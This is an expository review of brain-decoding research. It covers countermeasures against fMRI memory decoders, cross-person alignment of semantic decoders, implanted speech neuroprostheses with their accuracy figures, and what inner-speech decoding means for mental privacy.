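Classifiers that use whole patterns of activity are a closer comparison, but in one experiment people could still defeat them. Uncapher (2015) cites accuracies of up to 70 to 90% for decoding memories from fMRI, and describes vulnerability to countermeasures as one of the most significant open questions. The paper's experiment tested this with faces, some of which participants had studied beforehand. When participants answered truthfully, a classifier could reliably tell from the scan which faces were familiar.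 When they tried to conceal their memory, for instance by directing their attention elsewhere, its performance broke down and sometimes reversed, so that it tended to label studied faces as new.

Examiners can respond by changing the test. Some tests use the P300, an electrical response that scalp electrodes detect roughly a third of a second after a person sees something significant. Rosenfeld and colleagues showed in 2004 that an early version was vulnerable to countermeasures. They later developed the complex trial protocol, which separates recognising the probe from the participant's other task, so the two no longer compete for attention. The new version has resisted several countermeasures, according to *The effect of mental countermeasures*.

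*Countering Countermeasures* (Bowman, Filetti and colleagues, 2014) instead showed items so quickly that most of them stayed on the fringe of awareness. The researchers reasoned that slow presentation gives people time to identify an item and then apply a trick to it. People can still notice a familiar item at the faster speed, but it is hard for them to attach a private meaning to an irrelevant item they have barely seen. Both redesigns changed the conditions of the test instead of analysing the same recordings more closely. The Texas team's resistance test, by contrast, covers only the case in which participants knew about the decoder and nobody had adjusted it to counter their resistance.

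On its question-and-answer page, the university gives a flat "No" when asked whether an authoritarian regime could use the system on someone without their knowledge. But according to Freeman, Tang said at the press briefing that "this could all change as technology gets better" and called for policies to protect mental privacy. The 2023 paper also warns that later decoders might not need the subject's cooperation, and that even inaccurate output could do harm if someone deliberately misinterpreted it. The decoder still produces sentences when a person successfully resists, and an interrogator could present those sentences as a confession.

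## Moving an fMRI decoder from one person to another

In 2023, the Texas decoder performed barely above chance on people who had not supplied training scans. Tang and colleagues tested this on each of their three main participants by training a decoder on scans from six other people and running it on the participant's responses to "Where There's Smoke".

The output had almost nothing to do with the story, but it was still fluent English, so someone who saw only this text could not tell that the decoder had failed. When the crying stranger first appears, all three participants' own decoders had described a woman in distress. At the same point, the decoders trained on other people produced a passage about wanting to be seen as an adult, one about a drive that ends with someone saying "you have to go away", and one about getting stitches in an arm. At the line about the driver's licence, participant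 3's own decoder had come very close to the original, but the text from the decoder trained on other people was about a room of screaming children.

The likely cause is that the team matched the brains by the shape of the cortical surface, which aligns corresponding folds. Roughly the same regions handle meaning in everyone, but the arrangement within those regions differs from person to person. Two voxels at the same spot in the same fold may respond to different topics, so a decoder that treats them as equivalent will decode much of its input incorrectly.

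### Learning a map between two brains

The alternative is functional alignment, which matches brains by their responses instead of their shape. Two people hear or watch the same thing, and software learns which pattern in one brain goes with which pattern in the other. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, applied this to the Texas decoder. (A journal version followed in *Current Biology* in 2025.) The procedure has three steps:

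1. A reference participant listens to ten hours of stories, and the software fits an encoding model to the scans in the usual way.
2. The new person and the reference participant each hear the same stories, or watch the same silent films. The software then fits a linear model for each of the reference participant's voxels, which predicts that voxel's activity from the new person's voxels. Together these models make up a converter.
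3. The new person hears a different story. The converter turns the new scans into an estimate of how the reference participant's brain would have responded, and the reference participant's decoder searches for text that fits this estimate.

Write $g_i(t)$ for the activity of the new person's voxel $i$ at time $t$, and $r_j(t)$ for the reference participant's voxel $j$. The converter computes

$$\hat{r}_j(t) = \sum_i C_{ji}\, g_i(t),$$

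with weights $C_{ji}$ that bring $\hat{r}_j$ close to $r_j$ during the shared story or film. The converter itself never deals with words, so the second step needs no transcript. It only needs scans of two people at the same point in the same story or film.

Tang and Huth treated each of their three participants in turn as the new person and used the other two as references. They combined the two reference decoders to make the result less dependent on the quirks of either. With 70 minutes of alignment data, decoding scored 9.2 standard deviations above chance when the shared material was stories and 8.3 when it was silent films. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3.

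These figures are based on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and are given in units of the spread of scores that chance produces. A result of 9.2 therefore leaves no real doubt that the text depended on the scan, but it does not mean the text was 60% as good as that from the person's own decoder. Tang and Huth describe the transferred decoder as recovering the story's meaning with less precision and consistency.

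They also compared the converter with decoders trained only on the new person's data, using the same number of minutes from that person for both. The converter did better with both stories (about 8 to 128 minutes) and film (about 8 to 64 minutes). It also draws on 20 hours of story scans from the two references, but what matters for a patient is their own time in the scanner.

Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*, says the advance cuts training from 16 hours to one. That is about right for the new person's scanner time, but it leaves out the loss of quality. The intended users have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Many of them have trouble understanding speech as well as producing it, so they may struggle with hours of recorded stories. Aligning with silent films avoids this problem. The 2024 paper describes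 help for aphasia as a future possibility and reports no results from patients. According to Airhart, the team has since begun working with aphasia researchers.

It is not surprising that silent films can help calibrate a decoder, since the 2023 decoder could already decode a little from people watching them. Parts of the brain respond to meaning in much the same way however it is conveyed. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* supports this with different data. It found that decoders each trained on more than one kind of stimulus did better on written captions and mental imagery than decoders trained on one kind. It also found the shared representations in widespread areas of the temporal, parietal and frontal cortex.

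### Why a linear map can be enough

A simple model shows when a converter should work. Let $z$ be a list of numbers describing the meaning of what someone is hearing at a given moment. Suppose that the new person's response is $g = Az$ and the reference participant's is $r = Bz$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how each brain lays out that meaning across its voxels. The right converter is then

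$$C = BA^{+},$$

where $A^{+}$ is the matrix that undoes $A$.

In an invented example with two voxels, the reference participant's voxel 1 responds to people and voxel 2 to places, while the new person's voxels do the reverse. A story about a crowded party gives $r = (1, 0)$ in the reference participant but $g = (0, 1)$ in the new person. If the reference decoder receives $g$ unchanged, it will produce text about a place. The converter only has to swap the two numbers, and it can learn this from two shared moments, one about people and one about places.

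Three things can go wrong, even in this tiny example. If every alignment film shows empty landscapes, the converter never learns what to do with people. If the recording blurs the new person's two voxels together, no converter can separate them again. And if the two people do not share $z$ at all, because they understand the story differently, there is nothing for the converter to match. (Moving an activation reader between two language models raises the same questions about their activations.)

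*Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI* (2026) trained the final stage of a decoder on one person's responses to images and used it on another person without retraining it. Performance collapsed without the map that aligns the two people's data, and substantially recovered with it.

### The same distances in different brains

In the two-voxel example, the party and an empty landscape each produce different responses in the two people, but the distance between the responses to the two scenes is the same in both brains. So researchers don't need to match voxels to check whether people organise meaning in the same way. They measure the distance between one person's responses to each pair of sentences, then compare the table of distances with someone else's.

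Guo and colleagues did this across languages. They used scans of people listening to *The Little Prince*, 49 in English, 35 in Chinese and 28 in French, with about an hour and a half of scanning per person. They picked 24 evenly spaced sentences from each of nine sections of the book. Pairs of sentences that produced very different responses in listeners to one language tended to do so in listeners to another. Some directions in the space of responses also matched across languages, such as those from abstract to concrete sentences and from non-social to social ones. The agreement was weakest in brain areas for sensation and movement, and grew towards the association areas, which combine information from many sources.

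All these people heard the same book in the same order, so part of the similarity could come simply from being at the same point in the narrative. The shared structure was stronger in the real data than in any of several scrambled versions. A test with a different book is more convincing. The researchers trained a decoder on the Chinese listeners and ran it on scans of native French speakers hearing 18-second passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 97 of them in French and 79 in English. It was better than an untrained network at picking the right passage from 12 candidates.

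These French speakers had supplied no calibration data. SemDecoder learns a separate input layer for each training participant, which converts that person's scans into 256 numbers in a common space. A new person has no such layer, so the software runs their scans through every training participant's layer and averages the results. SemDecoder also generates text this way. When it was trained on one language and tested on another, in all six directions between English, Chinese and French, its text scored higher each time than text generated without brain data. The test used a whole section of the book that had been kept out of training, which avoids a common flaw in decoding studies, where parts of the test text leak into the training data.

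This does not necessarily contradict the 2023 failure, because "barely above chance" is still above chance and both teams had first aligned the brains by anatomy. Averages over dozens of listeners can reveal an effect too faint to be useful for a single person. Choosing among 12 known passages is also far easier than writing out an unknown story. Scoring above text written without a scan is a low bar, though the new decoder may well transfer better than the old one.

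A little data from the new person helped. The researchers fitted new input layers to as few as two sections of the book, or roughly 20 minutes of listening. Models already trained on speakers of the other two languages did better than models fitted to the same sections alone, and this was also true with four and six sections.

### When other people's data helps

Two large comparisons disagree about whether it is worth training one decoder on many people.

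The team behind *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* found almost no benefit. Three of their eight participants had 13.5 hours of training data each, and the other five had about 4. Given a scan, the decoder ranked about 2,000 candidate passages, and the researchers counted how often the right one was in the top ten. This happened 27% of the time for the three people with the most data and 6% of the time for the others. Chance is about 0.5%. (The paper gives 0.05%, which is the chance of being right with a single guess.)

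They then trained shared networks on all 255 combinations of the eight people, leaving out the extra hours from the first three. Each person had their own first layer, and the group shared all the later layers. For each participant, they took the best result from any combination that included that person, which should make pooling look better than it is. Pooling still gave little or no gain, and with large networks some people's scores fell. The results were nearly the same whether participants had heard the same stories or different ones.

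d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, came to a more encouraging result with 723 people. Their participants read or listened to sentences in English, French or Dutch during EEG or MEG, a method that measures the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. The decoder's task was to identify single words. In the best case, the right word was among its top ten out of 250 candidates 37% of the time, against 4% by chance. Accuracy rose as the researchers added people to the training set, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of people, with no clear sign of levelling off.

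The amount of data per person probably explains much of the disagreement. The 723 participants supplied about 772 hours, or little more than an hour each. Other people's data can help a lot when someone has only an hour of recordings, but it may add little once they have four hours or more. Tang and Huth's results fit this explanation, since other people's scans helped when the new person had supplied two hours or less. But it is still an inference. The two comparisons also used different kinds of recording, and eight people may be too few for a network to learn how brains vary.

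Like the fMRI team, d'Ascoli and colleagues would still use a fixed budget to record a few people for many hours. They add that data from so few people is a poor basis for a decoder that should work on people it wasn't trained on. Their own decoder still needs some recordings from each new person because, like the shared fMRI networks, it has a layer fitted to each participant.

### A case where nothing transferred

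Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, found no sign that EEG patterns for imagined speech carry over from one person to another. They used three public datasets in which people imagined saying words, short phrases or single speech sounds. They trained a decoder on each person and tested it on everyone else in the same dataset. None of the 482 pairings beat chance after they corrected for the number of tests, and the average in each dataset was within 0.6 percentage points of chance. They also compared each person's table of distances with other people's, much as Guo and colleagues did, and found no more similarity than they got by shuffling the labels.

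However, the decoders were poor even on the people they were trained on.

| Dataset | Chance | Same person | Another person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five phrases, 15 people | 20.0% | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Four words, 10 people | 25.0% | 26.0% | 24.5% |
| Four words, 14 people | 25.0% | 29.9% | 25.3% |

If a decoder barely works on the person it was trained on, its failure on someone else shows little. Adeika and Osuagwu accept this and rely mainly on the first dataset, where decoding within one person clearly worked. But they suspect that muscle activity explains that success, because accuracy was highest at the frequencies that muscles contaminate most. If they are right, the failure to transfer may show only that people tense their muscles differently, which leaves open whether people share a code for imagined speech.

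The alignment methods they tried were also much weaker than a converter. These methods adjust the overall statistics of each person's recordings without using labels, so they could not match one person's trials to the corresponding trials in another. Tang and Huth's converter gets this correspondence from the shared story or film.

In the EEG data, the contrast between imagining and resting did transfer. A decoder could tell the two apart in new people about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adeika and Osuagwu then ran it on the two seconds before the imagining began, when participants were taking in the prompt and getting ready to say it. The decoder labelled 66% of these periods as imagining, compared with 61% of the periods in which people really were imagining. It had learned to detect some change that follows the prompt. Success on new people therefore doesn't prove that a decoder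 detects what its designers intended.

### What the new person has to supply

The studies look less contradictory when the amount of data from each person stands next to the result.

| Study | Recording | Data from the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | fMRI, heard story | None | Barely above chance |
| Guo and colleagues | fMRI, heard passages | None | Better than without brain data |
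| Guo and colleagues | fMRI, heard passages | About 20 minutes or more | Other people's data helped |
| Tang and Huth | fMRI, heard story | 70 minutes | 54 to 60% of the own-data score |
| d’Ascoli and colleagues | EEG or MEG, single words | About an hour on average | Other people's data helped |
| *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* | fMRI, heard stories | About 4 hours or more | Other people's data did not help |
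| Adeika and Osuagwu | EEG, imagined speech | Unlabelled trials | Chance |

In the fMRI studies, people seem to share much of the geometry of meaning but not its layout across voxels. Anatomy alone predicts the layout only roughly, so a decoder that relies on it gets a faint signal. About an hour of matched recordings is enough to learn a usable map between people, and with several hours a decoder can learn the new person's layout directly. The EEG result doesn't fit this pattern, possibly because the recordings contain too little information about imagined speech for any map to transfer.

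Tang and Huth point out that the new person still has to cooperate in supplying the alignment data. The earlier resistance tests suggest that the person also has to cooperate during decoding, by following the story. But the alignment data no longer has to involve language, even though the decoder produces text. A volunteer who watches silent films for a vision study could give researchers what they need to decode stories the volunteer hears later. Tang and Huth worry that people will not see this connection when they agree to a scan.

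The reference participants don't have to be scanned at the same time, either. In principle, if an archive holds someone's responses to a known film, researchers could show that film to new reference participants years later and build the converter then. None of these studies tried this, and differences between scanners would make it harder. It's also unclear how well a converter would work for someone who watched the film reluctantly and let their mind wander. Still, getting 70 minutes of attention from a reluctant person is much easier than getting 16 hours, especially with a film.

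## Decoders that read attempted speech from implanted electrodes

People who have lost their speech to paralysis can often still try to speak. Implanted electrodes can record the activity this produces in the speech motor cortex, which controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. Decoders that use these recordings get nearly every word right under good conditions, while the Texas fMRI decoder gets most words wrong. However, these decoders depend even more on the individual than the fMRI decoder does, because no two implants record the same neurons.

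The best-documented user is a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023, and his speech was so slurred that he communicated at about seven words per minute through expert interpreters. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes each in his speech motor cortex. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes how the decoder works and how he used it over nearly two years.

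### From voltages to words

The software reduces each electrode's signal to two numbers every 20 milliseconds. The first is how often the voltage crosses a threshold, which is roughly the number of nearby nerve impulses. The second is the signal's power in the frequency range of those impulses. With 256 electrodes, this gives 512 numbers per time step.

A recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next, turns these numbers into probabilities for phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs a probability for each of 39 English phonemes, for silence, and for a "blank" that adds no sound. (About 600 days after the surgery, the team replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the kind of network that most language models use. The outputs stayed the same.)

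To train the network, the researchers show the man a sentence and he tries to say it. They then know which phonemes he attempted, but not when. A microphone is little help with someone this ill: *Decoding the decoder* (2026), which reanalyses recordings from another person with ALS, describes the audio as unintelligible. The usual solution is a training method called connectionist temporal classification. Suppose the word is "cat", with the phonemes K, AE and T. Over six steps the network might output K, K, blank, AE, AE, T. Merging repeats and deleting blanks leaves K, AE, T, so this string counts as correct, and so does K, blank, AE, T, T, T. Training raises the total probability of all such strings:

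$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \prod_t p_t(\pi_t).$$

Here $x$ is the recording, $y$ is the true phoneme sequence, and the sum is over every string $\pi$ that collapses to $y$. $p_t(\pi_t)$ is the probability the network assigns to the string's symbol at step $t$.

The decoder then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the most likely ones, using a simple language model that predicts each word from the few before it. A large language model re-ranks the best candidates. In an invented example, the network scores "pill" at 0.6 and "bill" at 0.4 after "I need to pay the". If the language model rates "bill" 50 times as likely as "pill" in that position, "bill" scores far higher overall. The language prior therefore matters here too, but mostly when words sound alike and the network gives them similar scores.

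### Error rates since 2020

Several years ago, decoders could achieve very low error rates, but only on a small set of sentences. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) lists a 2020 study by Makin and colleagues in which the word error rate was about 3% for the best participant. That participant could speak normally, and the test used new repetitions of 50 sentences that were also in the training data.

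Two papers in the same 2023 issue of *Nature* brought decoding much closer to open conversation. In *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023) used electrode arrays inside the cortex of a person with ALS. Metzger and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of the brain, and also animated a talking avatar. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, the Willett decoder ran at 62 words per minute, with an error rate of 9.1% for a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% for a 125,000-word vocabulary. The Metzger decoder reached 78 words per minute with 25% of words wrong.

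In 2024, *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* reported the first results from Card's team with the man described above. On the first day, the decoder reached 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training data. After another 1.4 hours of data, it reached 90.2% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and its accuracy later settled at 97.5%.

The Willett and Card teams both released their recordings, which became the Brain-to-Text benchmarks of 2024 and 2025. Competitors decode sentences whose true text the organisers keep hidden. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes BIT, a system that took first place on both benchmarks.

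| System | 2024 benchmark | 2025 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network and language model (baseline) | 9.76% | 6.67% |
| BIT and language model | 6.35% | 4.06% |
| BIT and language model, ensemble | 5.10% | 1.76% |
| BIT, end to end | 15.67% | 11.06% |
| BIT, end to end, ensemble | 10.22% | 7.76% |

An end-to-end system skips the separate phoneme stage and feeds the brain data directly into a language model that writes the sentence. BIT's headline result is an end-to-end error rate of 10.22% on the 2024 benchmark, down from the previous best of 24.69%. About nine points of that drop came from the new model, and the other five and a half came from using an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several trained copies. The two-stage version remains more accurate on both benchmarks.

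Much of the progress since 2023 is due to better software, because the 5.10% word error rate comes from the same person's recordings as Willett's 23.8%. But competition entries can use methods that a live decoder cannot. BIT, for instance, processes the whole sentence at once, including the parts after the word it is decoding.

### Nineteen months of use at home

The 2026 results from Card and colleagues are better evidence of what these decoders can do in practice. The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present. Care partners needed about 20 minutes a day to connect it. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, kept a full-time job, and chose the decoder over his older communication devices.

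He also rated the sentences, with instructions to mark one as correct only if every word was right. He rated 53.3% as correct without changes, 12.9% as correct after he fixed them on screen, 26.1% as mostly correct, and the remaining 8% or so as wrong.

These figures are well below the 99.2% word accuracy that the newest version achieved when he copied sentences from a screen, partly because his sentences averaged nearly 11 words and one wrong word makes a sentence imperfect. He also came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring but reduced accuracy on prompted sentences to 96.5%. If each word had an independent 96.5% chance of being right, about 68% of his sentences would have been perfect. The rest of the gap probably reflects fatigue, unusual topics, and his habit of running several sentences together. Most of the sentences also predate the newest decoder.

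All of this comes from one man who had cables running through his skull to a cart of computers. Paradromics (2026), a company that makes a fully implanted device, announced in September that its first user had answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren by phone.

### Why these decoders are so much more accurate than fMRI

The most obvious advantage of implanted electrodes over fMRI is speed. At 56 words per minute, with around four phonemes to a word, each phoneme lasts about a quarter of a second. The electrodes supply a dozen or so time steps for each phoneme, while a single two-second fMRI scan would span seven or eight phonemes.

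The decoder also predicts phonemes, which are much closer to the output text than meaning is. Once the software has the right phonemes, a pronunciation dictionary gets it most of the way to the words. A decoder of meaning has no such shortcut, since thousands of sentences can share a gist. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, point out that low-level targets such as phonemes are more vulnerable to noise and drifting signals, while high-level ones make it easier for the language prior to overwhelm the brain data. They add that the brain represents articulation in fairly compact areas and meaning more diffusely, which helps explain why a few small arrays are enough for speech.

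The mistakes reflect the difference in targets. *BrainWhisperer* (Boccato, Olak and Ferrante, 2026) presents an end-to-end decoder with an error rate of 8.7% on the 2025 benchmark, along with a sample of its output ranging from its best sentences to its worst. The decoder produced "weeks" for "wish" and "like" for "league", which are similar in sound, whereas the Texas decoder's mistakes were similar in meaning, with alcohol in place of cigarettes. The worst sentence in the sample was a string of unrelated words beginning "turquoise teams dollars", which came out as "cocquoise teans publicly". All three words count as errors, but the first two sound like the originals. With no grammar for a language model to exploit, the output was bad English that still followed the brain signal.

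The last advantage is that the user wants the decoder to work. He repeats known sentences to supply training data, settles on a way of speaking that suits him, corrects mistakes, and confirms correct sentences, which become further training data. Users of brain-computer interfaces can also learn to produce signals that suit their decoder, as Khajehnejad and colleagues describe, but this may have mattered little here. When Card's team replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, accuracy did not drop, even temporarily. One would expect some loss if the man's brain had adapted to the old decoder.

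No experiment separates the effects of these three advantages, so it's hard to say how well an attempted-speech decoder would work on an unwilling user. The easiest defence would be not to try to speak. Boccato and colleagues write that users can also disrupt decoding by silently counting or talking to themselves, but they did not test this. The Texas team found no significant effect from counting.

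### Different neurons on different days

An electrode records the few neurons that happen to be near its tip, so electrode 17 in one person has no counterpart in anyone else, even if the surgeons aim for the same fold of cortex. Even in the same person, electrode 17 doesn't record exactly the same signals a month later, because tissue shifts slightly, neurons stop firing, and the electrode ages.

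Card and colleagues measured how much the signals changed over time by calculating how much activity at each electrode rose when the man spoke. They then compared the resulting patterns between days using cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns with identical proportions and 0 for unrelated ones. On three of the four arrays, it stayed above 0.6 even for days more than 18 months apart. The fourth array responded little to speech in the first place. They call this quite stable, which is fair for an implant. But a decoder has to distinguish P from B, and the signals that separate those sounds could change considerably even if the much coarser contrast between speaking and resting keeps a similarity of 0.6.

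The standard remedy is to give each day its own input layer. In the recurrent version of the decoder, the first step is

$$\tilde{x}_t = f(W_d\, x_t + b_d),$$

where $x_t$ holds the 512 numbers at time $t$, $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the matrix $W_d$ and offset $b_d$ belong to day $d$. All days share the rest of the network. If an electrode's baseline has merely risen since yesterday, a change in $b_d$ will fix it. If a neuron's signal has moved from one electrode to its neighbour, only $W_d$ can put it back where the shared layers expect it.

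A full matrix needs more than 260,000 weights for each day, a lot to learn from one morning's sentences. Boccato and colleagues replace it with

$$W_m + A_d B_d,$$

where $W_m$ is shared by all the days in a 30-day period, and $A_d$ and $B_d$ are thin matrices that together contain far fewer weights. Card's transformer goes further and learns only an offset of 512 numbers for each day, which worked better for that network than a full transformation. It had trained on months of varied recordings, so the shared layers had presumably learned to cope with most of the drift themselves.

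In daily use, the software creates a new offset once it has five or six sentences from that day. It then keeps adjusting the whole network in the background, using the day's sentences mixed with some from three earlier days. It accepts a change only if it improves accuracy on sentences held back for checking. The man chose to do between zero and 20 calibration sentences each morning.

Some implants need less recalibration. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a man with ALS operated computer applications through electrodes on the surface of his brain. Median accuracy was about 91% over three months without recalibration. Each surface electrode averages over many more neurons than an electrode inserted into the cortex, so losing a few neurons probably matters less. But the decoder only had to distinguish six commands, a task that tolerates much more signal drift than decoding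 open speech does.

Language models do not drift from day to day, but after further training, a small correction to an old activation reader's input might keep it working. This is only an analogy, and we can't tell from the electrode results how large the correction would need to be.

### Transfer between patients

Since a separate input layer can absorb the difference between two days, it might also absorb the difference between two people. But Card's participant passed 90% accuracy with the full vocabulary after less than two hours of his own data, so other people's recordings could save someone like him only a couple of hours before the decoder becomes useful. They could save more for patients who tire quickly and for reaching the highest accuracy, which currently takes about 10,000 sentences per person according to Boccato and colleagues.

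Training a speech decoder on more than one person's data goes back at least to a 2020 study by Makin and colleagues, which reports that adding a second person's data cut word errors by up to 36% in selected pairs of participants. The person whose speech was being decoded still had to supply training sentences.

*Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a phoneme decoder trained on the Willett and Card datasets together. Each day in each dataset has its own affine transform (a matrix and an offset, as above) that maps that day's recordings into a shared space. The joint decoder matched or beat decoders trained on one person. Joint training didn't reduce the amount of speech either person had to supply, since their datasets contain 12,100 and 10,948 sentences. A new person would have to supply enough speech to fit a linear transform or to fine-tune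 the network briefly. The decoder also worked on a dataset of inner speech after the researchers fitted only new transforms. However, according to Zhang and colleagues, that dataset includes recordings from the same two people, so some of this success may be transfer between tasks rather than between people.

BIT's drop from 24.69% to 10.22% also doesn't show that a new person can give less data, because the researchers fine-tuned the network separately for each participant on that person's full training set. Before fine-tuning, the network learned to fill in masked stretches of brain recordings, using about 98 hours from people and 269 hours from monkeys. The human recordings included the two benchmark participants' own, so neither was new to the network.

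The extra recordings helped most where labelled data were scarce. For inner speech with a 50-word vocabulary, where each participant had supplied only 500 to 700 sentences, this first stage cut word errors by 39 to 45%. Recordings from humans helped more than those from monkeys. Similarly, in the fMRI studies, other people's data helped most when a participant had supplied little of their own.

Boccato and colleagues also trained on several datasets at once, totaling about 18,000 sentences. This lowered their end-to-end error on the 2025 benchmark from 10.2% to 8.7%, though the training data still included the full training set from Card's participant. On a separate test set, word errors fell from 9.8% to 8.9% while phoneme errors rose from 8.6% to 9.5%. The additional data may therefore have improved the part of the system that produces English text more than the part that decodes neural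 activity.

### Patients with little time to give

Researchers at Duke University worked with patients who were awake during brain surgery, when there is little time to collect data. Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026), in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding*, recorded from dense grids of tiny electrodes on the brain's surface. They aligned the patients with canonical correlation analysis. If $X$ and $Y$ hold two patients' recordings, matched so that the same column corresponds to the same point in the same utterance, the method finds weights $a$ and $b$ that maximise

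$$\text{corr}(a^\top X,\; b^\top Y).$$

The method then finds further pairs of weights that capture what else the two recordings share. The resulting weighted sums form a common space where a decoder can train on everyone's data. This is functional alignment, as in the fMRI converter, but with spoken utterances instead of stories or films.

Decoders trained on the pooled data beat those trained on one patient. According to Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech*, pooling can therefore replace fully individualised training, which should make such decoders faster to deploy. A new patient still has to supply some recordings, because the alignment matches them with other people's. It is unclear whether the gain would extend to open conversation. An earlier study from the same group, described by He and colleagues, used 52 nonsense words built from nine phonemes.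 Its decoder picked the right vowel out of four 71% of the time.

Recordings from depth electrodes are harder to align across people because the electrodes are thin probes that sample scattered points, which doctors choose for medical reasons, usually to locate the source of epileptic seizures. Singh, Thomas and Li (2025), in *Transfer Learning via Distributed Brain Recordings Enables Reliable Speech Decoding*, used such recordings from a large group of people doing a demanding speech task. They trained a recurrent layer on the whole group, froze it, and adapted only lightweight parts of the network for each new person (ScienceBlog). The group decoder significantly outperformed decoders trained on individuals alone, even for people with few useful electrodes or short sessions, though each new person still had to do the speech task. Like the Duke patients, these participants could speak, so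 the software had a clear record of what they said and when, whereas someone who can't speak provides much poorer labels.

A decoder that needed no training data from a new person would be more useful to patients, but also more worrying for privacy. In *Transformer-based neural speech decoding from surface and depth electrode signals*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a network that can train on data from many people with electrodes in very different places. They hope it could eventually work for patients without any training data of their own.

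Tang, Spalding and Cogan (2026), in *Pretraining for Sample-Efficient Neural Interfaces*, tested a version of this on people watching films. Their network learned from unlabelled recordings and the brain region of each electrode. A simple classifier on top of it then needed only about 164 labelled examples to match the performance that had previously required 3,500. All the labels came from one person, and the classifier was tested on other people. It made yes-or-no judgements about the film or its dialogue, but performed poorly even with all 3,500 examples, scoring 0.608 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

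## Silent speech picked up without being offered

Decoders of attempted speech seem to protect privacy by design. They record from speech motor cortex, so someone who isn't trying to speak should give them very little to decode. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Sankaran and Chiong, 2026) reports that in most studies, the relevant neurons are only weakly active without a deliberate attempt to speak. Decoders of meaning lack this protection, since the Texas decoder also worked to some extent on silent films and imagined stories.

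But weak activity can still carry words, as Kunz and colleagues showed in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). T12, a 68-year-old woman with ALS, and T15, the man who uses his decoder at home, had supplied the recordings behind the Willett and Card decoders. T16 is a 52-year-old woman who had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before she joined the trial. T17, a 33-year-old man with ALS, depends on a ventilator and can move only his eyes.

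### A weaker copy of attempted speech

The first experiment used seven short words that shared no speech sounds. Participants tried to say the words aloud, mouthed them, imagined saying or hearing them, read them silently and listened to recordings of them. A simple classifier then had to identify each word from half a second of brain activity. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time.

For T12, the classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of the words she imagined saying. For T16, it did better on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%). Motor cortex therefore carries information about words that a person has no intention of saying, including words spoken by other people.

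Each word also produced much the same pattern of activity in every condition, only weaker when the person wasn't trying to speak. In T12's case, the distances between imagined words were about half as large as the distances between attempted words. As a rough model, the activity for word $w$ is

$$a_w = m_a + p_w \quad \text{(attempted)}, \qquad i_w = m_i + k\,p_w \quad \text{(imagined)},$$

where $p_w$ is the word's own pattern, $k$ is a number below 1, and $m_a$ and $m_i$ are the average activity in the two conditions.

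Motor cortex can prepare an arm movement without moving the arm, because it uses patterns at right angles to the ones that produce the movement. If the patterns for inner speech were likewise at right angles to those for attempted speech, a decoder of attempted speech would probably miss inner speech.

An fMRI experiment gives the weaker-copy account some further support. Cohen and Zhang (2026), in *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, asked eight people to repeat syllables silently in a soft or a loud inner voice. The louder the inner speech felt, the more active their speech motor areas were.

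### Decoding imagined sentences

Kunz and colleagues next built real-time decoders of imagined sentences for T12, T15 and T16, using the same kind of pipeline as for attempted speech. They trained each decoder on up to an hour of imagined sentences, plus older recordings of attempted speech. With a 50-word vocabulary, the word error rates were 24% for T12, 14% for T15 and 33% for T16. T15 and T16 also tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, with error rates between 26% and 54%. Those figures are imprecise because each session tested only 15 to 29 sentences.

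The participants could choose how to imagine the words. T15 settled on imagining his mouth moving while a well-known actor's voice came out. All three preferred inner speech to attempted speech because it took less effort and looked more natural. Kunz told The New York Times (2025) that the decoder was not yet good enough for conversation, but that newer, then unpublished trials had improved its speed and accuracy.

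In these sessions, the participants wanted the decoder to pick up their inner speech. Results from decoders trained only on attempted speech matter more for privacy. The researchers trained such decoders on sentences from a 50-word vocabulary and tested them on 30 imagined sentences from each participant. The decoders did better than chance for all three participants.

That is a lenient standard, however, because the researchers estimated chance by pairing the decoder's output with the wrong sentences, which can give an error rate above 100%. A decoder can beat that rate and still produce unusable text. For T12, the decoder output far more words than she had imagined saying, many of them duplicates. So the test shows that the output depended on the imagined sentence, but not that a reader could have worked out the sentence from it.

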